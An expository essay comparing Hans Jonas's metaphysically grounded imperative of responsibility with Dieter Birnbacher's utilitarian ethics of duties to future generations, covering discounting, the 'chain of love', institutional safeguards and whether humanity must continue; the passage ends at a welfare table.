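# Dieter Birnbacher's Critique and Reworking of Hans Jonas's Imperative of Responsibility

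## Jonas's case for a new ethics of technology

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) was a German-born Jewish philosopher who argued in *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979; in English *The Imperative of Responsibility*, 1984) that modern technology gives us a duty to secure the future of humanity. Dieter Birnbacher, a German utilitarian who judges acts and rules by the welfare they produce, accepts much of that duty but disagrees with Jonas about its basis and about risk. Jonas bases the duty on a metaphysics of nature, while Birnbacher bases it on an impartial concern for the welfare of future beings. On risk, Jonas would give priority to predictions of disaster, while Birnbacher would weigh the possible consequences.

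Birnbacher and Jonas both write about future ethics, which asks what people today owe to future people and perhaps to other future beings. Jonas came to it late. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015) recounts in *The Heuristics of Fear* that he studied with Husserl and Heidegger in the 1920s, emigrated in 1933, fought against Nazi Germany in the British army, and then taught from the 1950s at the New School for Social Research in New York. *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* was the first book he had written in German since emigrating. According to Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*, it appeared when the public was already alarmed by nuclear weapons and the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*, and the German environmental movement made it a reference work, though a selectively read one. Chernilo notes in *Responsibility* that Jonas complained the book owed its success more to the times than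 to the philosophy of nature underlying its ethics, which he thought was the original part.

### What technology has changed

Jonas (1981) summarized his starting point in *The concept of responsibility*. He argued that technological power has changed the nature and scope of human action. Since an ethics must match the kinds of action for which it provides the norms, he concluded that we must review ethical theory and, if necessary, revise it.

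The case for the first premise goes back to Jonas (1973), *Technology and Responsibility*, an essay whose order the book's opening chapter largely follows. Jonas begins with the chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at human cleverness. In it, man ploughs the earth year after year without exhausting it and nets fish without emptying the sea. If nature recovers on its own in this way, right and wrong concern only what people do to one another inside the city, and the good or harm of an act appears soon and nearby. "Love thy neighbour" and Kant's command never to treat people merely as means both assume that the agent and the other person share a present. Because people could do little at a distance, they had no need to look far ahead, and nobody blamed a careful agent for unintended remote effects.

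Jonas thinks that power and foresight no longer match. The biosphere has turned out to be vulnerable, and the effects of technical action now spread across the globe and across generations. Many of these effects are irreversible, and they accumulate. Each round of change alters the conditions for later action, so later agents face unprecedented situations for which experience prepares them poorly. Greenhouse gases, an example from Birnbacher's *Responsibility for Future Generations* (2009), fit this description. One journey or power station makes no noticeable difference to the climate, but all of them together do, and the people who suffer may be our great-grandchildren.

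Technological development also reinforces itself, because people have to keep inventing to manage the artificial environment they have already built, and each success rewards them for doing so. Our ability to predict falls behind the technical knowledge that gives us our power. Jonas concludes that we have a duty to find out as much as we can about remote effects and a duty to admit how much we cannot find out. His later rule about predictions of disaster is meant for people who have this power but cannot fully predict its effects.

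Jonas extends the diagnosis to technologies that people apply to themselves. If medicine could postpone death indefinitely, births would have to become rare too, and the world would lose the people who see it for the first time. Drugs or electrodes used to relieve psychiatric patients could next be used to control people whose behavior society finds difficult. Genetic engineers might redesign the human species. Jonas says he is neither predicting these developments nor giving a final judgment on them. He argues that earlier moralists took human nature as fixed and so left us no principle for deciding whether to change it.

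Jonas probably overstates how short-sighted earlier ethics was. Birnbacher (2006), in *What motivates us to care for the (distant) future?*, quotes Kant as saying that human beings cannot be indifferent to what befalls the species even in the most distant epoch. Birnbacher does not use the passage against Jonas, but it counts against any claim that nobody before the twentieth century had thought of distant generations. Jonas can still make the more modest claim that no earlier moralist had to treat the survival of humanity as something policy could secure or destroy.

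### The imperative of responsibility

Jonas models his principle on Kant's categorical imperative and gives it four wordings. In the main version, we must act so that the effects of our action "are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life", to which the 1979 book adds "on earth". In a negative version, those effects must not destroy the future possibility of such life. A simpler version is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." In the most general version, we must include "the future wholeness of Man" among the things we will in our present choices.

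Jonas's imperative forbids us to act in ways that make it impossible for human beings to go on living on earth, or to go on living as human beings. The word "genuine" adds the second condition. A future in which people survived but were drugged and managed like a herd would violate the imperative, even if they were all content.

Kant's test is whether I can will that everybody act on my maxim. Jonas reads this as a test of logical consistency, and he points out that there is no contradiction in the idea of humanity ending, or of present people gaining their happiness through the misery or non-existence of later ones. This reading is narrow, since Kant also rejected maxims that we can conceive as universal but cannot rationally will. Jonas's other objection does not depend on it. Kant's universal law is a thought experiment that an individual carries out in an instant. The actions that worry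 Jonas are usually collective, and they really do become universal because their effects add up and spread. He therefore addresses his own imperative to public policy more than to private conduct.

Jonas also says humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness permanently outweighed happiness, and even if immorality outweighed morality. A utilitarian cannot accept this as it stands. If every future life were worse than nothing, utilitarians would have no reason to want humanity to continue, whereas for Jonas the duty to continue it takes priority over any total of welfare. He needs an argument for that priority, and he thinks it can come only from metaphysics.

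### From purposes in nature to a duty that there be people

Jonas cannot justify the duty by saying that future people have a right to exist, because those who do not exist have no claims, including a claim to existence. In a passage that Theis quotes, he concedes that the duty is hard to justify in theory and that without religion it may be impossible to do so. He still tries, starting from Leibniz's question of why there is something rather than nothing and asking instead whether there *ought* to be something rather than nothing. To say that a thing ought to be is to say that it has value, so he needs an account in which value does not depend on what anyone happens to prize.

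Jonas starts with tools. A hammer is for hammering, and if its head flies off it is a bad hammer. That judgement follows from the hammer's purpose, whatever the speaker's tastes. But the purpose belongs to the hammer's maker and user. A court of law is different, because it can function only if the people who make it up themselves act with justice in view. Jonas then turns to the living body, using walking as his example. The legs are like tools, but the walker who uses them has purposes of her own, and those purposes have real effects.

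Jonas considers a cat lying in wait for a mouse. The cat has no plan or idea of its final goal, but it feels a lack, and its body has the patterns of behaviour ready. Jonas argues that even if bodily processes cause all of this behaviour and the feeling is a mere symptom, purpose must already reside in those processes if it is to have any effect. He finds purpose at the simplest level of life. An organism exists only as long as it keeps exchanging matter with its surroundings, and in Chernilo's account this makes its continued existence its own achievement and an end for itself. Jonas needs only the claim that things can go well or badly for living beings independently of what we think of them, not a cosmic plan. He concludes that because nature contains purposes, it also contains values.

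So far this establishes what is good *for* the cat. Jonas next asserts that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself, and that a world with purposes is infinitely superior to one without them. He calls this an "ontological axiom", a truth about being that he does not derive from anything more basic. He supports it indirectly, by arguing that anyone who tries to deny the worth of purpose is pursuing a purpose in doing so. Theis regards the reliance on metaphysics as what sets Jonas's ethics apart and also as its most problematic aspect.

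Jonas moves from the good to the "ought". He argues that if something is good, its mere possibility involves a demand that it become or remain actual. Only a being that can understand such a demand and has the power to act on it can have a duty. Human beings have power, know that they have it, and can choose how to use it, so they can be responsible, which means they can also fail to be. Franzini Tibaldeo quotes Jonas as saying that the capacity for responsibility belongs to being human as inseparably as speech does.

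If human beings disappeared, responsibility would disappear with them. Jonas therefore argues that our first responsibility is to keep responsibility possible, and concludes that "the existence of mankind comes first", whether or not our past conduct deserves it. This is a duty to ensure that beings capable of responsibility continue to exist, and we do not owe it to any particular future person.

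Jonas also values the rest of nature as more than our life-support. In one of the German extracts in the University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas (1903-1993)*, he writes that even if our descendants could lead a recognisably human life in a desolate and largely artificial environment, the abundance of life on earth would have a claim to our care for its own sake.

### Parents and the newborn child

Philosophers since Hume have objected that no statement of fact implies an "ought". Jonas replies with a concrete example, the newborn child, which Schmidt (2017) lists as the original object of responsibility in Jonas's ethics. A baby will die unless somebody looks after it, and Jonas holds that a person who sees it and can help sees at the same time that they ought to, without first needing a premise to connect the fact with a duty.

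Jonas also takes the relation between parent and child as his model of responsibility. When another's welfare comes under my control, through circumstances or by agreement, I have an obligation towards it. If I exercise the power and ignore the duty, I break a trust. Both the power and the duty run in one direction. Parents do not feed an infant in exchange for anything, and the infant owes nothing in return. Future generations are in a similar position, since we can do a great deal to them and they can do nothing for us. A moral theory that bases duties on mutual advantage has trouble with both cases. Jonas uses the statesman as a second model, because a statesman is also responsible for the whole life of others and its continuation.

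The comparison is limited because, unlike the crying baby, the people of the year 2500 do not exist, and whether they ever will may depend on us. The parental model makes one-sided duties familiar and guides how we treat whoever comes after us. Jonas still needs the axiom about purpose to show that somebody *should* come after us.

### The heuristics of fear and the priority of the bad prognosis

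The imperative requires us to protect genuine human life but doesn't define it. Jonas's method for finding out what it includes is the heuristics of fear, in which we imagine what could be lost in order to learn what we must protect. Jonas argues that we recognise an evil faster and with more certainty than a good, so moral philosophers must "consult our fears prior to our wishes". For example, people who have never pictured a society that manages its members by brain stimulation may not know how much they value making up their own minds.

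The fear Jonas has in mind takes effort, because the disasters will not happen to us. Nielsen-Sikora (2015), in *Ist das „Prinzip Verantwortung“ noch aktuell?*, describes Jonas's method as a kind of comparative futurology. We must gather enough information about possible remote effects and then treat the imagined evil as if it were real. The imagined future need only be possible, because its content teaches us what we care about however likely that future is.

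Jonas has a separate rule for deciding what to do, the priority of the bad prognosis. Put "primitively," the rule is that we should give the prophecy of doom more of a hearing than the prophecy of salvation. He also put it in Latin as *in dubio pro malo* (when in doubt, go by the worse forecast). Jonas presents the rule as a practical precept that makes uncertainty itself a reason to act. We cannot calculate the remote effects of our largest technical projects, but we know that they may be extreme and irreversible.

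The rule is most defensible when both predictions are about equally well grounded and the stakes are very high. Limited to such cases, it would not give a groundless scare priority over a solid forecast of success, and the duty to investigate would come first. It is harder to say how much evidence makes a prediction of disaster well grounded, and much of the later argument about the rule concerns this question.

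The rule rests on an absolute prohibition against staking "the existence or essence of man as a whole" on the outcome of an action, a phrase that *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes from the English edition. Jonas reasons that all action is partly a wager, and since our acts affect other people, we cannot avoid wagering some of what belongs to them. An agent may risk everything that others have only to avert the greatest evil, as when a statesman goes to war to save a nation from destruction, and never in the hope of a greater good. In the University of Vienna extracts, Jonas argues that big technological ventures fail this test because their promoters want to improve on what we already have, not to rescue what exists or end something unbearable. For Jonas, even an emergency would not justify a wager with humanity as a whole, because humanity has an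 unconditional duty to exist.

The resulting ethics puts preservation and prevention ahead of progress and perfection. Jonas warns that this modest aim may demand heavier sacrifices than any earlier programme of improvement did. He also answers those who mock failed prophecies of doom by arguing that such prophecies are made to prevent disaster, so one that turns out false may have succeeded.

### Birnbacher's texts on Jonas

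Birnbacher takes up these ideas in several places over some twenty years:

- **1988:** Birnbacher's *Verantwortung für zukünftige Generationen* ("Responsibility for Future Generations"), the book-length statement of his own future ethics.
- **2006:** *What motivates us to care for the (distant) future?*, a paper for a Paris seminar. Birnbacher cites Jonas's "first commandment", not to endanger the future existence of mankind, as a value that people in industrialised countries now widely recognise.
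- **2009:** *Responsibility for Future Generations*, a lecture in Warsaw. Birnbacher credits Jonas with pointing out how growing power and growing foresight extend our responsibility. He explains the heuristics of fear as a rule to avoid risks before seizing opportunities, which in Jonas's own terms is closer to the priority of the bad prognosis.
- **2010:** a chapter on emotion and technological risk.

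## Birnbacher's account of what we owe future generations

In his Warsaw lecture, Birnbacher agrees with Jonas that responsibility grows with power and foresight. He adds that the more we can foresee, the harder it is for an agent who would rather do nothing to plead ignorance. Jonas was more concerned that foresight was falling behind power. Birnbacher concedes that we can still barely foresee the effects of our actions, but he derives the new duties from the knowledge we do have.

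According to Czekalski's *Odpowiedzialność za przyszłe pokolenia we współczesnej filozofii*, Birnbacher argues in his 1988 book that updating widely accepted general moral principles is enough, so we do not need a new ethics for future generations. Moral norms already concern the future, since "ought" refers to something not yet done, and concepts such as "human being" or "animal" apply to a being whenever it lives. Birnbacher extends total utilitarianism to later people. On this theory, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare over all beings and times.

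### Responsibility beyond small groups

Werner Becker, a critic of long-range ethics, argued in 1989 that we cannot separate responsibility from its original setting, the social roles people have in small groups. He argued that if we demand it of people in the abstract, for the sake of others they cannot know, it becomes anonymous and vague.

Birnbacher grants that the prototype of responsibility is tied to a role, such as a father's responsibility for his children or a teacher's for her students. But the concept is not limited to its prototype. It makes sense to say that a stranger is responsible for another stranger, or that people today are responsible for the future, so Jonas's "total responsibility" is not a contradiction in terms. Birnbacher uses the phrase more loosely than Jonas, who called a parent's responsibility total because it covers the child's whole life. Birnbacher means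 a responsibility that extends beyond any particular role.

Birnbacher argues that responsibility for future generations, even if coherent as an idea, would apply to nobody if its supposed bearers could not act at all, if present actions had no significant distant effects, or if the bearers had no influence, even indirect, on the developments that alarm us. He thinks it is beyond dispute that present actions have such effects. The other two conditions seem harder to rule out, because "mankind" and "the present generation" never decide anything. Birnbacher answers that such words are shorthand for demands on the most influential collective agents, chiefly governments and leading industrialists in the industrial countries. He also includes senior officials, lobbyists and academic advisers. He thinks politically active citizens tend to overestimate their influence but do have some.

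This settles who has to act, but the people who benefit remain as unknown as Becker said. Birnbacher takes this seriously as a problem about motivation.

Birnbacher sets no date at which our duty to future generations ends. It covers the whole future, as far as we can predict it. An extinct species, for example, is lost to every later generation. He does not expect the sums of welfare to become infinite, because the number of future generations is certainly finite. Some philosophers, including John Rawls on Birnbacher's reading, limit the duty to the next two generations because we will never meet members of any others. Birnbacher replies that we already accept duties to people we cannot identify, such as the duty to avoid imposing a risk when we don't know in advance whom it will harm. He argues that one of the main social functions of moral obligation is to replace personal loyalty and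 reach beyond the people we feel close to.

### How much the present has to save

Under Birnbacher's utilitarian standard, we must save or invest as long as later people gain more welfare than we lose. If leaving a forest standing took ten units of welfare from us and gave later people twelve, we would have to leave it standing. Birnbacher understands welfare as the satisfaction of people's own needs and preferences, not as money. An extra thousand euros adds less to a rich person's welfare than to a poor person's, so the duty to save weakens as later people grow richer. If resources were inexhaustible, the richest generations would owe nothing, because later people would gain less from further saving than the savers lost.

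The burden of saving for future generations falls on the poor. A generation rebuilding its country after a war, for example, would have to save a great deal for descendants who will probably live much better. Birnbacher calls this unfairness "undeniable" and proposes to reduce it by limiting earlier generations' obligations to what is reasonable, since they could not accept them otherwise. In his view, we are not automatically obliged to bring about the ideal outcome. He would not ask today's poorest countries, which have enough problems of their own, to save for the future.

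He also remarks that the duty seems much more acceptable if later people will be worse off than we are, because our sacrifices then avert disasters rather than only making well-off people richer. But when Schudy (2012) interviewed him for the *Intergenerational Justice Review*, he said the best guess was that people would be better off than they are today. The duty's acceptability therefore depends mostly on the limits of reasonableness. Saving natural goods could avoid this problem, since Birnbacher also said in the interview that he expects them to become scarcer and people to want them more as they grow richer. A wealthy descendant might gain much more from a surviving forest than from additional capital.

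On a minimal reading of the Brundtland Report, the United Nations document that made "sustainable development" a political slogan, sustainability requires each generation to pass on as large a stock of resources as it inherited. Birnbacher regards this as clearly insufficient, though he knows that even this is hard to achieve politically. If the next generation is 50 percent larger and inherits the same stock, each member has only two thirds as much. The philosopher Gregory Kavka therefore proposed counting resources per person. The minimal standard also does not account for how much a country had to begin with, so Japan and the Netherlands score well on some sustainability scales partly because they had little natural capital left to lose.

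Birnbacher's other objection, which follows from his utilitarianism, is that a rule of mere conservation lets us refuse a small sacrifice that would bring later people a large benefit. He suggests that our descendants may think it a huge waste that we burned mineral oil as fuel when they could have used it as a raw material for chemicals. He finds a similar fault in applying Rawls's difference principle, which favors the worst off, across generations. If technical progress makes each generation better off than the last, the earlier generation is always the worse off and need not save for the later one. If past generations had followed this principle, everybody would have stayed at the level of hunter-gatherers. Rawls himself adopted different principles for justice between generations.

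### Discounting

The duty to save would shrink quickly if future welfare counted for less. Economists commonly discount, giving a future benefit or harm less weight than an equal present one. Birnbacher accepts this for money, provided we can expect a real return on savings. At 3 percent a year, we can cover a bill of 100 euros due in fifty years by setting aside about 23 euros now. If we treated lives in the same way, 100 deaths in fifty years would count as about 23 deaths today. The return on savings cannot justify that, because it makes money grow but doesn't make a later death less bad. Birnbacher does allow us to give a future harm less weight because it is less certain to occur, as more distant harms usually are, but not merely because it lies in the future.

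The British philosopher R. M. Hare thought that discounting future welfare broke the rules of moral language. Moral judgements must be universalizable, which means that we must judge cases alike if they are alike in all relevant respects, and Hare denied that position in time was relevant. Birnbacher agrees with the conclusion but thinks the argument fails. The principle that everyone should do more for their children than for their grandchildren, and more for their grandchildren than for their great-grandchildren, favors the near future. Yet it is universalizable, because it mentions no particular person or date and every generation can apply it to its own descendants.

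Birnbacher argues that preferring one's own time is wrong because it is biased. Only an impartial judgement could win everyone's assent, and from an impartial point of view nobody's welfare counts for less because of when they live. He cites Adam Smith, who observed that a man would lose more sleep over the loss of his little finger than over the deaths of a million strangers, but who still wanted an impartial observer to correct this feeling. Birnbacher's correction of Hare makes the argument more accurate but easier to resist. Opponents who prefer their own time can no longer be shown to be inconsistent, so Birnbacher has to persuade them that morality requires impartiality at all.

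Rohbeck (2010), in *Geschichtsphilosophie und Zukunftsethik*, accepts that we must not give future people's needs less weight, but objects that weighting all periods equally produces an ethics without time. He argues that utilitarians treat people in the distant future as our contemporaries and assume that their needs will stay the same, which can turn care into paternalism. The warning about needs is fair, but it does not count against equal weight, since we can give people's wishes full weight without knowing what they will be. Rohbeck himself cites a later essay by Birnbacher and Christian Schicha among those that allow for changing values and recommend keeping many different goods available.

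### Ideal norms and practice norms

The only reason Birnbacher allows for favoring the near future is pragmatic. People may ignore norms that are too demanding, so it can make sense to demand less of them. The 1988 book accommodates such reasons by distinguishing ideal norms, which state what a fully rational and impartial agent would do, from practice norms, which are the simpler rules that real people and institutions should follow.

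The demand to maximize welfare across all generations is an ideal norm. No ministry could do the calculation, and self-interest would distort many attempts at it. In his 2006 paper on motivation, Birnbacher notes that people with a strong motive to break a principle become worse at recognizing when it applies. This is a reason to prefer rules that leave little to interpretation, though he does not offer it as an argument for practice norms.

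Czekalski lists four practice norms from the book and observes that they are mostly negative. The norms are that we must not endanger the existence of the human species; should avoid polluting the environment; should preserve world peace and not expose future generations to risk; and should reduce hereditary disease by not bringing children with genetic defects into the world. A follower of Jonas could accept the first three, at least in this brief form, without sharing any of Birnbacher's utilitarianism. The fourth is far more contentious because it restricts couples' decisions about having children.

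### Why future people move us so little

Most people in rich countries already accept that we have duties to later generations, so getting them to act on this principle is harder than persuading them of it. Birnbacher describes four steps from principle to action: accepting the principle, adopting it as one's own, recognizing the situations to which it applies, and acting. People tend to stop after the first step. In a 2001 survey in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, half the respondents saw a high or very high potential for catastrophe in climate change, but only 11 percent connected responsibility for it with their own behavior.

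A sense of duty is usually too weak to overcome competing motives. Love and sympathy reinforce it in our dealings with people around us, but these feelings depend on meeting somebody. We spend money to rescue a trapped miner whose face we have seen, even when the same money would save more lives if spent on prevention. Future people, like those whom prevention would save, are only statistics to us. Self-interest adds little, because our great-grandchildren cannot protest or punish us and can reward us only with a good name after we are dead. Birnbacher doubts that the hope of being remembered motivates many people.

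Uncertainty weakens the motive further. People are more willing to act when they believe their action will work, but someone who saves energy for the distant future depends on the cooperation of other people now and of every generation in between, any of which could use up what was saved.

### The chain of love

Birnbacher's solution is to look for motives that aim at something near and benefit the distant future as a side effect. His main example is the "chain of love", an idea from the philosopher John Passmore. Each generation cares only about its children and grandchildren, who in turn care about theirs, so concern passes down the generations without anyone having to love a remote descendant.

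Birnbacher uses a small calculation with six generations to show how this could work. Each generation's compound welfare is its own welfare plus 0.5 times its children's compound welfare and 0.25 times its grandchildren's. In the first scenario, a foreseeable shortage, for instance of energy, lowers welfare from generation 4 onwards. In the second, generation 1 gives up half of its own welfare to develop a substitute, such as nuclear fusion.

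| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own welfare, no investment | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Compound welfare, no investment | 5.938 | 5.688 | 4.375 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Own welfare, with investment | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Compound welfare, with investment | 7.75 | 9.25 | 8.5 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The calculation starts with generation 6, which has no descendants, and works backwards. Without the investment, generation 5 has 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and generation 4 has 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 2. Continuing this way, generation 1 has 2 + 0.5 × 5.688 + 0.25 × 4.375 = 5.938. With the investment, it has 1 + 0.5 × 9.25 + 0.25 × 8.5 = 7.75. Generation 1 is therefore better off by its own standards if it makes the sacrifice, even though the shortage would have begun with its great-grandchildren, whom it does not directly care about.

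Birnbacher does not mention that, on these numbers, generation 1 in effect discounts the welfare of later generations. Multiplying the weights through the chain gives 0.375 for generation 4's own welfare, 0.3125 for generation 5's and 0.25 for generation 6's. Suppose an investment would take one unit of welfare from generation 1 and give three to generation 6. The duty to maximize requires the investment, but generation 1 would count the gain as only 0.75 and would refuse. The chain of love supplies a motive for much of what Birnbacher's ethics requires, but not all of it.

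Jonas also begins with parents, but he treats their one-sided care as the model of the duty itself. Birnbacher derives the duty from impartiality and relies on parents only to supply the motive. He accepts that this motive may be partly selfish, and mentions that many parents hope for their children's help in old age. The chain helps with a weakness in Jonas's comparison, because it doesn't require anyone to respond to people who do not yet exist as they would to a crying baby.

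There is some evidence that such care passes from one generation to the next. Birnbacher cites experiments by Kimberly Wade-Benzoni in which subjects divided a resource between themselves and later subjects, who stood for later generations. Subjects were more generous if they believed the previous owner had been generous to them. This suggests that one selfish generation could make later generations less generous too.

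Birnbacher himself calls the model "hopelessly unrealistic" for treating whole generations as single agents. Decisions are made by politicians, economic planners and heads of families, who differ greatly in what they can do for those who come after them. Wealthy parents leave money to children who would be well off without it, while the regions where future shortages will probably hurt most have the least to invest in preventing them. The model's calculations leave out these differences, and the fact that a rich family's affection for its own grandchildren does not help anyone else's.

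He therefore also considers other indirect motives. People who love Bach's music or a particular landscape want it to survive them, and members of a nation, a church or a profession care about its future. Such loyalties can be dangerous, and Birnbacher names imperialism and colonialism as long-term projects that harmed later generations. Other people want to give their lives meaning by contributing to something that will outlast them. All these motives may also lead us to preserve things nobody will need while present problems go unsolved.

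### Speaking for people who do not yet exist

Since no motive is reliable enough, Birnbacher wants societies to bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. Constitutions are well suited to this because they are harder to change than ordinary laws. His examples from the German Basic Law are article 115, which at that time tied public borrowing to public investment, and article 20a, which commits the state to protecting natural resources for future generations. Independent commissions can serve as a kind of collective conscience, but he would not let them make law, because experts must not usurp the people's sovereignty.

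Future people also need somebody to argue for them. Birnbacher proposes appointing spokespeople or ombudsmen at every level from local to international, and extending the group lawsuits that associations can bring on behalf of nature. He also takes up the lawyer Edith Brown Weiss's proposal for a global court. Even if it could not impose sanctions, a court or commission could publicly denounce governments that allow, for example, the clearing of rainforests.

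The 1988 book describes how such representation might work inside a planning body. As Czekalski recounts it, one or more members act as advocates for future people and use theory, intuition and imagination to work out what hardships a decision would cause them. This resembles Jonas's heuristics of fear, but Birnbacher adds that the advocates must not uncritically adopt irrational fears or wishful thinking about the future.

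Measures to protect future generations have to pass through democratic politics, which is slow. In the interview with Schudy, Birnbacher rejected the idea that a dictatorship might protect the environment better, and he accepted that some irreversible damage would occur while democracies reached decisions.

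## Does the duty to the future need a metaphysics?

A reader can accept Jonas's warnings about technology and the duty he defends to protect humanity's future while ignoring his philosophy of nature. Theis calls this the ontologically "weak" reading of *Das Prinzip Verantwortung*. This reading would not have satisfied Jonas, who thought that only metaphysics could explain why there should be people at all. Birnbacher tries to answer that question without metaphysics.

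### From purposes to duties

Jonas infers a duty from purposes in nature. Since G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903), philosophers have called this kind of inference, from "is" to "ought", the naturalistic fallacy. Birnbacher does not accuse Jonas of it in his Warsaw lecture, but a utilitarian with Birnbacher's views would probably argue as follows.

Things can go well or badly for a cat, and this matters because a cat can suffer. It is harder to see why a bacterium's purposes should matter, since nothing pleases or hurts it. Even if it has purposes, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to promote them. The malaria parasite also keeps itself alive by exchanging matter with its surroundings, but nobody concludes that we should help it.

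Jonas can answer that he never said every purpose deserves support, only that a world with purposes is better than one without. But then his argument depends on this axiom, which no biologist could discover by studying organisms. A world containing only bacteria would also satisfy it. To derive a duty to keep human beings in existence, Jonas also needs his claim that responsibility has special value.

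Jonas knew that the axiom was a weak point. Theis reports that he called it intuitively certain but was unsure whether it was true by definition. In a footnote he conceded that his argument was partly *ad hominem*, because it exploits our spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible alternatives. If both are logically possible, someone who sees no value in purpose as such isn't contradicting herself. By 1985 Jonas had conceded more. Böhler (2017), in *Was gilt?*, quotes him as saying that his theory of value was a "metaphysical faith" that justified only "an option", and that he could not get beyond this, although that would be necessary.

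Theis concludes that Jonas never proves that being is better than non-being, because he does not define "being" clearly enough. The claim may hold for organisms, but it makes little sense to say that it is better for a stone to exist than not, unless one assumes something like a creator. Burckhart (2012), in *Ethik der Verantwortung*, finds a similar gap in Jonas's next step, the argument that human beings must take responsibility because they can. Burckhart objects that we can derive a duty from a metaphysical idea of human dignity only if we assume that responsibility comes with being human, which is what Jonas had to prove.

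Schwarzwald (2024) defends Jonas in *45 Jahre „das Prinzip Verantwortung“*, arguing that he avoids the fallacy because his "ought" leaves room for refusal. A person can walk past a crying baby. If nature forced her to help, she would have no duty to do so. This shows that Jonas is talking about a duty and not an instinct, but it doesn't show that the duty follows from the facts.

Jonas thought the newborn was the best refutation of the charge. The example is convincing, but it gives us no reason to prefer Jonas's explanation, because a utilitarian can explain it just as well by pointing out that the baby is hungry and will suffer. Theis also doubts that the example can support a policy. Individuals and small groups may act on a feeling of responsibility, but a government that acts for the future of humanity needs arguments that other people can follow, perhaps even figures.

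### Reasons that other people can accept

Birnbacher states this last demand himself. We assign responsibility to others as well as ourselves, and he argues that we can expect them to take it on only if we give them reasons they can understand and accept. This rules out values we can defend only by citing an authority such as positive law, popular tradition or religion.

Birnbacher does not include metaphysics in that list, and Jonas argues for his position rather than appealing to authority. But it is natural to infer that the demand also counts against Jonas, because his arguments end in an axiom that he himself came to call a matter of faith. Suppose a government raises the price of petrol for the sake of people living in 2100. A citizen who believes that nature has no purposes cannot accept Jonas's reason for the increase, but she can accept that droughts will leave people hungry.

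The demand is ambiguous, because "can accept" may mean two things. If it means that people do accept the reason, total utilitarianism also fails the test, since many people deny that we should maximize the sum of welfare. If it means that people would accept the reason after careful thought, Jonas can claim that they would accept his axiom. Birnbacher therefore needs to find a value that is much less disputed than either total utilitarianism or Jonas's axiom.

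### Wants and ideals

Birnbacher thinks the satisfaction of needs and preferences is such a value. He defends a want-regarding axiology, in which value depends on whether people judge their wants to be satisfied. He contrasts this with Jonas's ideal-regarding axiology. Jonas, as Birnbacher reads him, wants to secure "the quality of men themselves" as well as their quality of life.

The two views can lead to different policies. Birnbacher says that if we were convinced future people would have no direct or indirect interest in a dying species, someone who counted only wants would see no obligation to save it, and might even deny that we were entitled to. On an ideal-regarding view, we might have to save it anyway, so that people could go on developing and enriching what they care about, or at least would not come to care about fewer things.

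This description fits Jonas only in part. Since he puts preservation ahead of progress, "no lowering" is closer to his position than "continued development".

Birnbacher argues that people have long debated values such as virtue, dignity, justice, harmony and beauty, and can go on doing so. But he says everyone who has seriously proposed a theory of value has accepted that what a person experiences as positive and satisfying is objectively good, apart from its consequences. He concludes that satisfaction comes before the other values, since we may hold others responsible only for the sake of values that anybody can accept. He calls this advantage higher "universalizability". The word here means something closer to general acceptability, whereas in his criticism of Hare it meant judging like cases alike.

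The claim of universal agreement is probably too strong. Kant thought that an impartial observer could take no pleasure in the unbroken happiness of someone without a good will. On that view, a torturer's enjoyment isn't good at all, not even a small good that its consequences outweigh.

Even if everyone did agree that satisfaction is good, it would not follow that it is the only value or the most important one. Doctors all agree that relieving pain is good, and they may disagree about how far to go in prolonging life, but this doesn't show that relieving pain matters more. Birnbacher also needs the premise that when we ask people to make sacrifices, we should rely on the values they are least likely to dispute. This is plausible for taxes and laws, but it is a principle about justifying demands, and it leaves open whether a world of satisfied people is the best one.

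Jonas's example of a drugged and managed population tests this. Suppose that over several generations people come to live on a drug that keeps them content. They have enough to eat, never make an important decision, and don't miss doing so. By their own judgment, their lives are going very well, perhaps better than ours. Jonas would still say that we had failed in our duty.

Birnbacher does not discuss this case in his lecture, but he could reply in several ways. People alive today don't want to be managed like this, so doing it to them would frustrate their wants. The population would also depend completely on whoever supplied the drug, and might be helpless when something unexpected happened. And people who can learn, argue and fall in love may get more satisfaction from life than people who are merely calm. These replies would probably be enough to reject any realistic government proposal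 of this kind.

They do not remove the problem, because we can add to the example that each generation agrees to the change, the supply is safe and everyone is more satisfied than before. Birnbacher would then have to accept the result, and he seems prepared to, since he says he understands the priority of wants "in a quite strict and literal way". Even with a safe supply, many people would still feel that something had gone badly wrong.

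A related difficulty is that present people partly determine what later people will want. A government could therefore do its duty by saving the forests or by raising children who do not miss them, and the second might be cheaper. Birnbacher can answer that the children might change their minds, or that they would have enjoyed the forests more than whatever replaced them, but not that it is simply worse to be a person who doesn't care about forests.

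Jonas can say that, but then he has to say which ways of being human are genuine. Theis points out that Jonas never does, and asks who would have the authority to decide. A theory that relies on an image of the "true human being" could easily turn into ideology. Theis suspects that Jonas's image comes from the biblical idea that God made human beings in his own likeness. If so, it rests on the kind of reason that Birnbacher's demand excludes. Jonas does better when he uses the ideal only to rule things out. People who cannot agree on what a fully human life is may still agree that the drugged population has lost something important.

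### Must humanity continue?

Birnbacher and Jonas disagree about whether there must be future people, as well as about how they should live. Jonas thinks we have a duty to continue humanity, however unhappy future people would be. The German philosopher Günther Patzig denied in 1983 that there was any such duty. According to Birnbacher, Patzig thought that we must provide for the needs of the people who will live anyway, but that it would be regrettable rather than morally wrong if humanity became sterile, as long as this harmed nobody.

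Birnbacher's answer lies between Patzig's and that of several Catholic theologians who think humanity must reproduce even if life is not worth living. On the total view, the continued existence of human beings has a high value as long as they regard their lives as worth living, but survival at any cost is not the aim. Birnbacher calls the disappearance of conscious life a "moral disaster", even if it happened subtly and caused no additional harm.

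An invented example shows how the positions differ. Ten people live at welfare 5, where zero marks a life that is neither worth living nor worse than nothing. They can have ten successors or none, and the choice does not affect their own welfare.

| | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No successors | 50 | 5 |
| Ten successors at 4 | 90 | 4.5 |
| Ten successors at −1 | 40 | 2 |

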